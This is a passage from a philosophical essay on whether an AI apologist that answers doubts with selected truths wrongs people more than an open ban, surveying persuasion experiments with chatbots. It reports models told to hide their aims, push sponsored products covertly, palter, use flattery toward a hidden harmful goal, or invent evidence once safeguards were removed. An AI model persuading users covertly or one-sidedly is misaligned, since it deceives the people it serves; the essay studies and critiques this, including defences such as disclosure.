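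Begby assumes that Hannah starts with a justified belief, and a numerical example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a stranger tells her that the official account is false. Beforehand, she thinks he is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right nine times out of ten, or no better than a coin toss. If she has seen all twenty documents and thinks the official account has a 16.5% chance of being true, she should now think there's a 61% chance that he is a good judge. If she has seen only the favourable eight and thinks the account has a 96% chance of being true, she should think there's only a 21% chance that he is a good judge. The selection has changed what she thinks of anyone who might correct her, as well as what she thinks of the founder.

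The stranger would still lower Hannah's confidence from 96% to about 92%. Begby argues that disagreement can even make someone more confident, but this would happen to Hannah only if she thought such people were wrong more than half the time. He thinks political opponents can come to see each other this way. That is a strong belief to hold about a stranger, and an apologist would have to do much more than leave out a farm to convince her of it.

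### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke noticed an argument that seems to allow people to ignore all evidence against anything they know. Applied to Hannah, it starts from her knowledge that the founder gave the land away freely. If he did, then any evidence that he didn't is misleading. She should ignore misleading evidence. So she should ignore any evidence that he didn't, including letters she hasn't opened yet. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would stop her from learning from any evidence against what she thinks she knows.

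In 1973 Gilbert Harman gave what is now the standard solution, which is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before Hannah reads about the rent, she may know that the founder gave the land away freely, and may be entitled to conclude that any evidence against this would be misleading. Once she has read about it, she may no longer know this. If so, she has no basis for calling the letters misleading and has to take them seriously.

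But the paradox returns if someone has warned Hannah about critics in advance. Suppose she has good reason to believe the official account, and a separate good reason to think that anyone who offers evidence against it is untrustworthy. Harman's solution relied on the letters weakening her belief. Now they can't, because she already has a reason to give them no weight. She seems entitled to ignore them and any later evidence from critics.

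That attitude is sometimes right. A bank may tell its customers that it will never phone to ask for their PIN, and that anyone who does so is a thief. A customer who gets such a call should hang up, however convincing the caller sounds. Kripke accepted that people can reasonably ignore some evidence, such as arguments for astrology. But suppose Hannah has a counterpart in the next valley, whose parents taught her that the founder was a swindler and that anyone who defends him is in the elders' pay. Each young woman would be entitled to ignore whatever the other showed her. No document could settle their disagreement, and each would have reached the other's conclusion if she had had the other's childhood. It's hard to accept that good reasoning requires this.

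One way out is to ask what the warning is based on. The bank knows what its own staff do, which gives its customers a reason to distrust the caller that doesn't depend on whether they find him convincing. The elders would need a reason that covered everyone who could produce evidence against the account, including the bank's clerk, a visiting historian and Hannah's grandmother. It's hard to think of anything these people would have in common except having contradicted the account. If that is the only reason to distrust them, the distrust depends on the belief it is supposed to protect. Letters that cast doubt on the account then cast doubt on the warning too, and Harman's solution applies again.

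An apologist can avoid the problem by answering objections on their merits. If the apologist shows that one of the twelve unfavourable documents is a forgery, that document stops counting. If Hannah has seen all twenty documents, her confidence should then rise from 16.5% to about 23%. The other eleven unfavourable documents keep their full weight, and she can check the evidence of forgery for herself. Discrediting the people who raise objections is much more powerful, because it also leads her to dismiss objections she hasn't heard and the apologist has never answered.

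It is still legitimate to question a source. The letters are testimony, and it matters whether the tenants were honest and in a position to know. But a fair doubt about a witness gives a specific reason, leaves room for other evidence that she was telling the truth, and applies equally to witnesses on the other side. An apologist that suggests the tenants who wrote the letters may have exaggerated out of a grudge should also suggest that the grateful families it quotes may have exaggerated their praise in the hope of another year without rent. Doubts about the people who found the deeds don't change the fact that the deeds are in the founder's name.

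## Experiments on how strong and how noticeable tailored persuasion is

The twenty documents show how far selected truths could mislead Hannah if she took them at face value. Only experiments can show whether a chatbot moves real people that far, and whether they notice. People who worry about a personal apologist usually assume that talking to an AI system changes people's beliefs, that tailoring adds to the effect, and that people don't notice. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly since 2024, and have much better evidence that conversation changes beliefs than that tailoring adds much to the effect.

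### How far a conversation moves belief

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about political issues from a list of 707. They first rated their agreement with several statements on an issue from 0 to 100. The model then argued for a position the researchers had picked in advance, and participants rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges but continued for seven on average, which took about nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

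Across all the set-ups, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved it by almost 12. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If Hannah were typical and gained ten points of confidence from one evening's conversation, she would still have about four of them after a month.

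The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and "deep canvassing", in which a canvasser listens at length and swaps personal experiences. The most persuasive instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences between set-ups. Real people therefore seem to respond to many favourable facts somewhat as the trusting Hannah did, although these averages can't show how carefully anyone weighed the facts.

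Many of those facts were wrong. The researchers had a language model check 466,769 claims, after testing it against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system with all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

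The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. This matters for Hannah, because her apologist tells her only truths. If falsehoods were what persuaded people, we could learn little about her apologist from these experiments. Since they apparently weren't, an apologist with plenty of material might be almost as persuasive when limited to the truth.

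Klenk's account of manipulation seemed to fit the system that learns which answers keep doubters from leaving, and one of the training methods resembles that system. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and participants saw the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A village could afford to do the same, and its system could learn to leave out the farm without being told to.

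People hold many political opinions loosely, and may defend a faith harder than a view on public-sector pay. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, well under half the average shift on policy issues in the British experiments.

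### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a closer match for the official account of the founding, because people who believe them often care about them and have been told many times that they are wrong. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with a model that argued against it.

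In the first experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, which used the newer GPT-5.2, it fell by 14.6 points, against 1.4 among people who chatted about something unrelated. Most people went on believing. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. Among people in the first experiment who called the theory very important to their view of the world, confidence fell by about 8 points. Among people in the second whose friends and family mostly shared the belief, it fell by about 7 points more than in the comparison group. Both descriptions fit Hannah, so these figures are probably a better guide to her than the averages.

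The researchers then changed one feature of the conversations at a time. Halving the length of the answers, presenting the exchange as a debate, and telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference. Only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. A model that had to persuade without them lowered confidence by just 3.8 points. This gives some support to the view that answering people respects them as reasoners, since these believers seem to have changed their minds because of the reasons they were given.

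The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and assigned each a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the three experiments that used GPT-4o, a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, the chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects in both directions.

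So the method doesn't favour the truth when the model is free to lie, but it did when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, while arguing for them now raised it by only 4.6. In about one conversation in seven, the model failed to argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it once it had started listing facts. A truthful apologist for the elders might likewise occasionally argue for the tenants.

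Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing one-sided answering with true reasons. It partly corrects the picture from the twenty documents, where an apologist for a false account could normally persuade Hannah as well as an apologist for a true one. In this experiment, the truthful case for a theory that was probably false had about two fifths of the effect of the truthful case against it. The gap might be smaller for the founding. It's hard to find true facts that suggest the moon landing was faked, but there may be plenty that make a founder who did some good and some harm look good.

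The model still had an effect of 4.6 points. About 6% of its claims were false despite its instructions, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise a suggestive fact or leave out the context that explained it.

After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started. Hannah couldn't get quite the same help, because her apologist has made no false claims to rebut.

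Developers also have some control over this. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so people who talked with it came to believe it less.

### How much tailoring adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring in three ways. They gave models a person's starting opinion and the person's reasons for it, trained models on conversations that came with details such as age and political party, and used the same details to train the model that scored replies. When the three methods were pooled, tailoring added 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4, and no method added more than one point.

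This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that a personal apologist is powerful because it's personal. The 0.43 points measure what having a file on someone adds to a conversation with her. They leave out the value of answering her actual doubt, because even the untailored chatbots could read and respond to everything people typed. If Hannah asked about the deeds, an apologist that knew nothing else about her would still talk about the deeds.

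A better-known result seems to point the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information about its opponent, and that its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information. Because this comparison varies both the type of debater and access to personal information, it can't show how much of the advantage came from the information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the wider findings on tailoring as conflicting.

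Two experiments from 2026 separated kinds of tailoring more carefully and had different results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to read a case for and a case against each of three anonymous drug companies, then rank the companies. The investors next talked with a chatbot that defended a ranking the researchers had assigned to it, and then ranked the companies again. All three companies were reasonable choices, so there was no right answer for the chatbot to reveal.

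For half of the investors, the chatbot matched its manner of speaking to their personality. Separately, for half of them it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. The recommendation and the underlying evidence stayed the same. When the arguments suited their situation, 59.2% of investors changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when they didn't. Tailored framing also moved investors further towards the chatbot's ranking. Style matching raised the share who changed from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Framing changed how investors ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each one.

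In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), tailoring backfired. The researchers told 407 British participants about an invented city planning flood barriers, where experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. A chatbot then argued that the experts were exaggerating, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. It told some participants that it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and then did so with analogies. With some it was also warm, using praise and emojis.

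The plain chatbot, neither tailored nor warm, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the chatbot about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and so did warmth alone. A chatbot with both features did about as well as the plain one. Tailoring and warmth barely affected decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

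The kind of tailoring may explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot connected the evidence to what an investor wanted, such as safety or growth. Comparing flood barriers to greenhouses doesn't show a keen gardener why the budget should matter to her. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, and that tailoring and praise may have signalled an intent to persuade, though they didn't test either explanation. Tailoring also goes wrong when the persuader misjudges its audience. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals a model had tailored to the wrong sort of person worked less well than generic ones. Similarly, the forgiven rent would be a poor opening argument for Hannah if she had always found her grandmother's stories about the founder tiresome.

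When the apologist does have information about Hannah, its use of the grandmother is more like the framing that worked on the investors. But the apologist also chooses which facts she hears, and both of these experiments deliberately kept the facts the same for everyone. The British political experiments did let models give different people different facts, and tailoring still added less than a point. But those models had only a short questionnaire about each listener, and nobody in these studies talked to a system with years of their conversations to draw on.

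### Whether people notice

The investors noticed the difference: on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the framed advice 5.6 for how far it drew on their own situation, compared with 3.4 for the unframed advice. They also felt that the framed advice had influenced them more. Yet Rahman and colleagues detected no difference in how intelligent, trustworthy or correct they judged the chatbot to be. The investors seem to have known that it was using their personal details to influence them and not to have minded. That may be reasonable, since a good financial adviser should take a client's circumstances into account. But it means that an apologist could openly tailor its answers to Hannah without putting her on her guard.

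People were much worse at noticing that a chatbot was serving someone else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book to receive after the study. They secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was instructed to push those books, 61.2% of readers chose one.

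Afterwards, fewer than a quarter of the people who had talked with that chatbot said they had noticed any bias. The researchers also asked which books the chatbot had favoured and scored each person by the share of their guesses that were right, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9%, and it fell to 9.5% when the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

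However, only 40.7% of readers chose a sponsored book from the chatbot that concealed its aim, about 20 percentage points fewer than from the one that pushed openly. An apologist may therefore have to choose between being as persuasive as possible and as hard to notice as possible, although 40.7% is still nearly twice the share who chose one from the search page. A book is also a minor purchase, and Hannah would presumably be more suspicious of someone explaining away the founder's deeds.

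Researchers sometimes infer from rather thin evidence that people don't notice they are being persuaded. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of some of the acts and made neutral conversation about others. Judgments moved in the direction it argued for and stayed there two weeks later. For example, when it argued for leniency, immorality ratings fell from 7.5 out of 9 to 7.0, and were 6.8 at the follow-up.

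The experiment by Teng and colleagues is better evidence that such changes can last than that people don't notice them. The researchers infer that participants were unaware of the influence from the fact that they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a persuader while knowing that it is trying to influence them, as the investors apparently did.

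The conspiracy experiments suggest that people can recognize that a chatbot is taking a side and still not be able to tell whether it is misleading them. People who talked with the chatbot that promoted a theory rated it about as unbiased as others rated the chatbot that argued against one, and they rated its arguments as stronger. Hannah would have the same trouble with an apologist that told her which side it was on but didn't mention the farm.

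### What labels and warnings do

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Labeling a message as AI-generated does very little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a policy, with a label naming an AI or a human expert as its author, or with no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds.

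Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. A third saw no label, and a third saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. The rest saw that notice plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend, its method of persuasion and an order to keep its goal secret. The AI notice alone didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, probably because 98% of people had worked out that it was an AI. Adding the instructions halved its persuasive effect.

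| Experiment | What people learned | Effect without the disclosure | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI, plus its aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Costello and colleagues, arguing against conspiracy theories | The AI will try to change your mind | 10.9 points | 9.1 points (not a significant difference) |
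| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books, which carry a "Sponsored" label | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% (not a significant difference) |

In the conspiracy experiment, people who knew the AI's aim moved almost as far as people who didn't, which seems to contradict the halving. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it might have missed a moderate effect. The disclosures also differed. Participants in the conspiracy experiment heard only that the AI would try to persuade them, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's saw that someone had ordered the chatbot to hide its purpose, which is a better reason for suspicion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say how much each part of their notice contributed, because everyone who saw the instructions saw all of them.

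If Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result carries over, an apologist that admitted to being one-sided would still persuade people and so pass Breakey's sunlight test, but it would be about half as persuasive. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their heads but weren't significantly angrier, so the loss doesn't seem to come from irritation alone. Someone who learns that she is hearing one side should react roughly this way, though no one knows whether half was the right amount to discount.

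A general warning also doesn't show people where the slant is. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that does this during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal with tactics such as flattery. About half of them saw tags under its messages showing the tactic it had just used and the hidden aim behind it. People without the tags moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 3.3 points for people with them.

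This is a very large reduction, but outsiders would struggle to copy it. The tags were reliable because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing and the interface read those plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The elders could build something similar for their own apologist, but a critic in the next valley probably couldn't, because the critic would see only its polite answers. For Hannah, the most useful tag would mark an answer that left out a land sale, but a one-sided apologist would avoid disclosing that.

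Disclosure can also change people's opinion of a persuader without changing its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' bodily signals. After the researchers revealed this, people rated the chatbot less persuasive, but it moved their attitudes about as much as before. The disclosure always came partway through the session, so the lower ratings might only reflect the order of events.

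### Older experiments on defending a belief

Nearly all of these studies measure how well a chatbot changes someone's mind. The elders instead want to keep Hannah's belief intact when she meets a critic. Psychologists studied that problem in the 1950s and 1960s, and their results are relevant to deciding whether to leave out the farm.

In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an experiment in which American high-school students heard a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union wouldn't be able to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. One version gave only the arguments for this, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. At first, the versions worked about equally well. The net share of students who moved towards the speaker's view was 64% for the one-sided talk and 69% for the two-sided one. A week later, some of the students heard a second talk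 that argued the opposite. Among them, the net share was 61% if they had first heard the two-sided talk and 2% if they had first heard the one-sided talk.

In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. They chose these because people who have never heard a belief attacked have had no practice in defending it. On a 15-point scale, average belief was about 12.6 without an attack and 6.6 after one. Belief still fell to 7.4 among people given supporting arguments in advance, but only to 10.3 among those who had read some of the objections along with replies to them. This is the original evidence for inoculation. In a companion experiment, refuting some objections protected the belief almost as well against others that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

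Later studies broadly support the idea, with more modest effects. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which pooled experiments on inoculation and forewarning and found average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, between small and medium by the usual conventions. The AI experiments offer weak evidence of the same effect. Conspiracy believers who said the objections they had heard before were weak changed their beliefs less when the chatbot argued with them, while having heard many objections made no detectable difference. Nobody assigned people to hear weak objections, so it may only be that stubborn people are more likely to call objections weak.

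An apologist that never mentions the sale of the farm might satisfy Hannah tonight but fail badly when a cousin brings it up. One that raised the sale and addressed it would probably protect her belief better, and would also tell her the truth. The answer that respects her autonomy would then also be the one that keeps her loyal, at least when a critic is likely to reach her. If the elders could keep all critics away, they would lose nothing by leaving the sale out.

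But inoculation isn't always respectful. In the companion experiment, people also resisted objections that nobody had answered, which is close to what one would expect from Begby's account of evidential preemption. If Hannah hears good replies to two complaints about the founder, she may dismiss a third that has no good reply. A cunning apologist could choose to answer the two easiest complaints for that reason.

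### Short talks and lifelong beliefs

Most of the AI experiments involved strangers who were paid to talk for a few minutes and rated their beliefs immediately afterwards. Even the longest follow-ups were short. Hackenburg and colleagues waited a month, and Rahman and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Costello's team found a reduction in conspiracy beliefs that lasted two months. No one has followed doubters who talk with an apologist every week for years. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might tire of the same points. Warnings may also become less effective, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people could get used to a notice about a chatbot's aims.

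It's also unclear how well results about changing minds apply to keeping them unchanged. The people who heard a case for a conspiracy theory were unsure about it to begin with, and Costello and colleagues leave the question of entrenching existing believers to future work. Hannah may be easier to persuade than they were because she would like the official account to be true, though she may also be harder to satisfy, since she has read the letters and her home depends on the answer.

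Paid participants also have a reason to stay until the end. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. This is a smaller obstacle for an apologist, since people who bring it their doubts have already chosen to talk.

Developers have released stronger models since almost all of these experiments. The newest models in the British political studies date from the first half of 2025. Size alone may not matter much, because Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points. They found larger but less predictable gains from the later stages of training. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 2026 chatbot moved people by 12.6 points, not far above the best 2025 models, even though the researchers had picked issues on which the earlier chatbots did well.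 This rough comparison doesn't suggest a sudden leap in persuasiveness.

None of these experiments compares answering with blocking. The people who chatted about cats and dogs kept their beliefs almost unchanged, but nobody had refused to show them anything, so we can't infer from them how Hannah would react to a notice from the elders. A direct test would give people with the same doubt each a blocked page, a one-sided apologist or an even-handed adviser. Months later, researchers could ask what they believed, how well they could state the other side, and what they thought of the people who decided what they saw.

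## Whether an open ban wrongs people less than a hidden influence

Hannah knows from the notice on the blocked letters that the elders have kept something from her, and roughly what. But when the apologist leaves out the farm, she doesn't know that anything is missing. So perhaps the ban, although harsher, treats her more honestly and gives her less to complain about.

Most versions of this argument rely on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between coercion and manipulation. Coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone but, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". For example, a man who hands his wallet to a mugger still knows he would rather keep it, whereas a con artist's victim has come to want to hand over the money.

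Applied to Hannah, the argument goes like this:

1. A ban she knows about takes away one of her options but leaves her judgment as it was.
2. She can therefore judge the ban, resent it and look for a way round it.
3. If someone has steered her judgment without her noticing, she sees nothing to resent or get round.
4. So the hidden influence wrongs her more than the open ban does.

Step 1 is doubtful when the ban is on information. A seat-belt law takes away the option of driving without a belt, but it doesn't make a driver less able to think about whether to wear one. Hannah needs the letters to think about the founder. By blocking them, the elders remove both an option and some of the material she would have used to reach a decision. She can still judge the elders, but she is badly placed to judge the account they are protecting. Raz's contrast therefore works better for bans on products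 such as cigarettes than for bans on information.

The line between changing someone's situation and changing her mind is also less clear than it looks. The encyclopedia discusses a case invented by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him once the officer asks. She resembles Hannah in front of the notice, because she knows what has happened and can't prevent it. The officer resembles Hannah with an apologist she takes for a neutral adviser. Unlike the officer, who believes he did the right thing, the psychiatrist can at least complain about the rule afterwards. But if the elders' filter returned an empty search page, Hannah would be in both positions, because the elders would have changed what she can read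 and also led her to believe that there is nothing to read.

### The dispute over nudges

Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the best-known case against nudging in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes it at length. By autonomy, Hausman and Welch mean the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. They imagine that subliminal messages work and that a government uses them to get people to brush their teeth, by flashing an instruction on the screen during popular programmes. This might threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up resentfully has still chosen to, from a limited set of options, but the person brushing his teeth hasn't chosen in the same way.

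Hausman and Welch think some paternalism, such as seat-belt laws, is justified. But they argue that leaving every option open doesn't automatically make a method milder. Gingerich (2015) quotes them as saying that attempts to undermine someone's control over her own deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as overt coercion.

The apologist doesn't fit neatly into their contrast between nudging and rational persuasion. A subliminal message gives no reasons, while the apologist gives Hannah several good ones. They accept that an attempt at rational persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority instead of a sound argument, but they think a "huge difference in aim and attitude" remains. An honest persuader relies on facts and valid arguments, while a nudger exploits something like inattention to replace the other person's judgment with his own. The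 apologist relies on facts, but also on Hannah not noticing which fact is missing, so that the elders' view of how much the farm matters replaces the view she would have formed.

The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg (2016) thinks this sort of criticism depends on an unrealistic idea of informing people. *For Your Own Good* retells the lawyer William Simon's story about a client he calls Mrs. Jones, a black housekeeper in her sixties. She was charged with leaving the scene of a minor accident that she said the other driver, who was white, had caused. When the prosecution offered a plea deal, Simon insisted that the decision was hers. He explained the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and finished by saying that it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse, but changed her mind and took the deal after a more experienced colleague went through the same considerations, putting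 the disadvantages of a trial last and saying slightly more about the remote chance of jail.

Simon tried hard not to steer Mrs. Jones and seems to have steered her anyway. Lichtenberg concludes that outside philosophy the distinction between informing and nudging almost always breaks down, because a speaker has to leave things out and put the rest in some order. This is a good reply to anyone who objects that the apologist opened with the forgiven rent, but a weaker one to someone who objects that the apologist left out the farm. Both lawyers told Mrs. Jones about the risk of jail, even though it might lead her to the wrong decision.

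Another of Lichtenberg's examples is harder for critics of one-sided answering to account for. Researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages short documentaries about others in the region who had escaped poverty through planning and hard work. Six months later, the viewers were saving slightly more and enrolling more of their children in school. The researchers could have shown equally true films about people who tried and failed, but Lichtenberg thinks it would be peculiar to require that. She seems right, though the films were one-sided in much the same way as the apologist's answers. The difference may be that the villagers already knew plans often fail, so the films didn't hide this from them. Hannah has no such background knowledge about the founder's land sales. She also asked what happened, whereas the films were meant to encourage people to try something.

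Lichtenberg also points out that refusing to nudge people doesn't free them from influence. If a cafeteria manager won't put fruit at the front, soft drink makers will still pay for the best spot in the vending machine. The elders could say something similar, since Hannah will meet the founder's critics whether or not the community answers them. This gives the elders a good reason to answer the critics, but much less reason to leave things out when they do.

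Lichtenberg favours nudging over coercion because she thinks coercion intrudes more seriously on liberty, provided that the nudge isn't deceptive. She also suggests that bans seem less objectionable when they restrict a third party, such as a seller of cigarettes, instead of the person they are meant to protect. That suggestion doesn't apply well to information. If the elders persuaded the archive to withdraw the letters, they would be restricting the archive and not Hannah, but she would be worse off than she is with the filter, which she can get round by borrowing a friend's phone.

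### What Conly's defence of bans supports

The philosopher Sarah Conly prefers open bans to nudges, so her work seems to support the argument from Raz's contrast. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that governments should outlaw cigarettes and trans fats because people reason too badly to protect themselves. She thinks that if your neighbour is about to drink antifreeze in the belief that it's a sports drink, you should grab his arm even if he is indignant. She objects that nudging manipulates people, and so doesn't respect their ability to choose, yet still leaves them free to ruin their health.

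But Conly says she doesn't know whether bans are more respectful than manipulation. She just sees no reason why they would be less respectful, since people who use either method have stopped trusting someone else's judgment. She prefers bans because they work better. She also denies that such distrust is an insult, because she sees nothing disrespectful about estimating a person's abilities accurately. Her argument therefore doesn't support the view that the elders' notice is more respectful than the apologist's answers.

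Others also decline to rank the methods. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, holds that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons. They all insult people's dignity, fail to respect their autonomy, and replace the choices of people who know their own lives with the choices of outsiders who don't. *The Ethics of Public Health Nudges* rejects the view that nudges are systematically preferable to more controlling influences.

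One of Conly's observations does count against the apologist. People often defend nudges by pointing out that anyone with a good reason to choose differently still can. Conly replies that people with strong cravings or wild ideas will also resist a nudge, not only those with good reasons. Likewise, the community members who hold out against the apologist may be the angriest or most stubborn rather than those who weighed its answers best. The freedom to disagree with it is still worth having, but it doesn't ensure that the people who disagree will be those with good reasons.

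Conly's case for bans wouldn't help the elders much, though. She defends bans that help people reach their own goals, such as a ban on cigarettes, since most smokers wish they hadn't started. Hannah's goal is to find out whether the story she grew up with is true, and blocking the letters can't help her do that. Conly even praises compulsory schooling partly because it teaches children facts that a closed, conservative community might not want them to hear, so she would probably rather ban the filter than the letters.

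A ban on cigarettes also doesn't restrict access to the evidence about cigarettes. A smoker can read the medical research, decide that the ban is foolish and campaign against it. The elders' ban covers some of the evidence Hannah would need to show that it is a mistake. Even open censorship therefore resembles manipulation in weakening people's ability to argue against it.

### Who holds the key

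People can see a restriction and still have no say over it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, thinks this lack of control is what really worries critics of nudging. One party has *alien control* over another when it can influence her life and she doesn't control that power. The idea comes from republican political theory, especially the work of Philip Pettit. He thinks people are unfree whenever someone holds such power over them, even if that person never uses it. In one of Pettit's examples, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his candy cabinet, on condition that he can have it back with a day's notice. The partner interferes with his choices but doesn't dominate him, because the man controls the interference.

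Hannah can see the notice but can't make the elders remove it, and although she can close the apologist's window, she can't change what its makers set it to leave out. Because she controls neither influence, the open ban does no better than the apologist by Pettit's standard, unless members have some way of overruling the elders.

Visibility still matters, because people can't control a power they can't detect. Schmidt, following Luc Bovens, holds that a watchful person must be able to detect each instance of a nudge with reasonable effort and understand the intention behind it. Requiring everybody to notice every instance would be too demanding, since some people are absent-minded. But announcing the general policy isn't enough. If a government announced a programme of subliminal advertising, viewers still couldn't tell when it was influencing them.

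The notice on the letters easily meets that standard because it marks where something has been removed. The labelled apologist meets only part of it. A watchful Hannah who has read the label can work out that some answers leave things out, but she can't tell that the answer about the deeds is one of them, or that what's missing is a farm.

Schmidt also doubts that ordinary bans are as easy to see as seat-belt laws. Rules on car safety, drug approvals and farm subsidies all affect what people can buy, but few shoppers could say how. He uses these examples to argue that nudges are no more obscure than the rest of public policy, but they also count against the assumption that bans are open.

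### The case against bans

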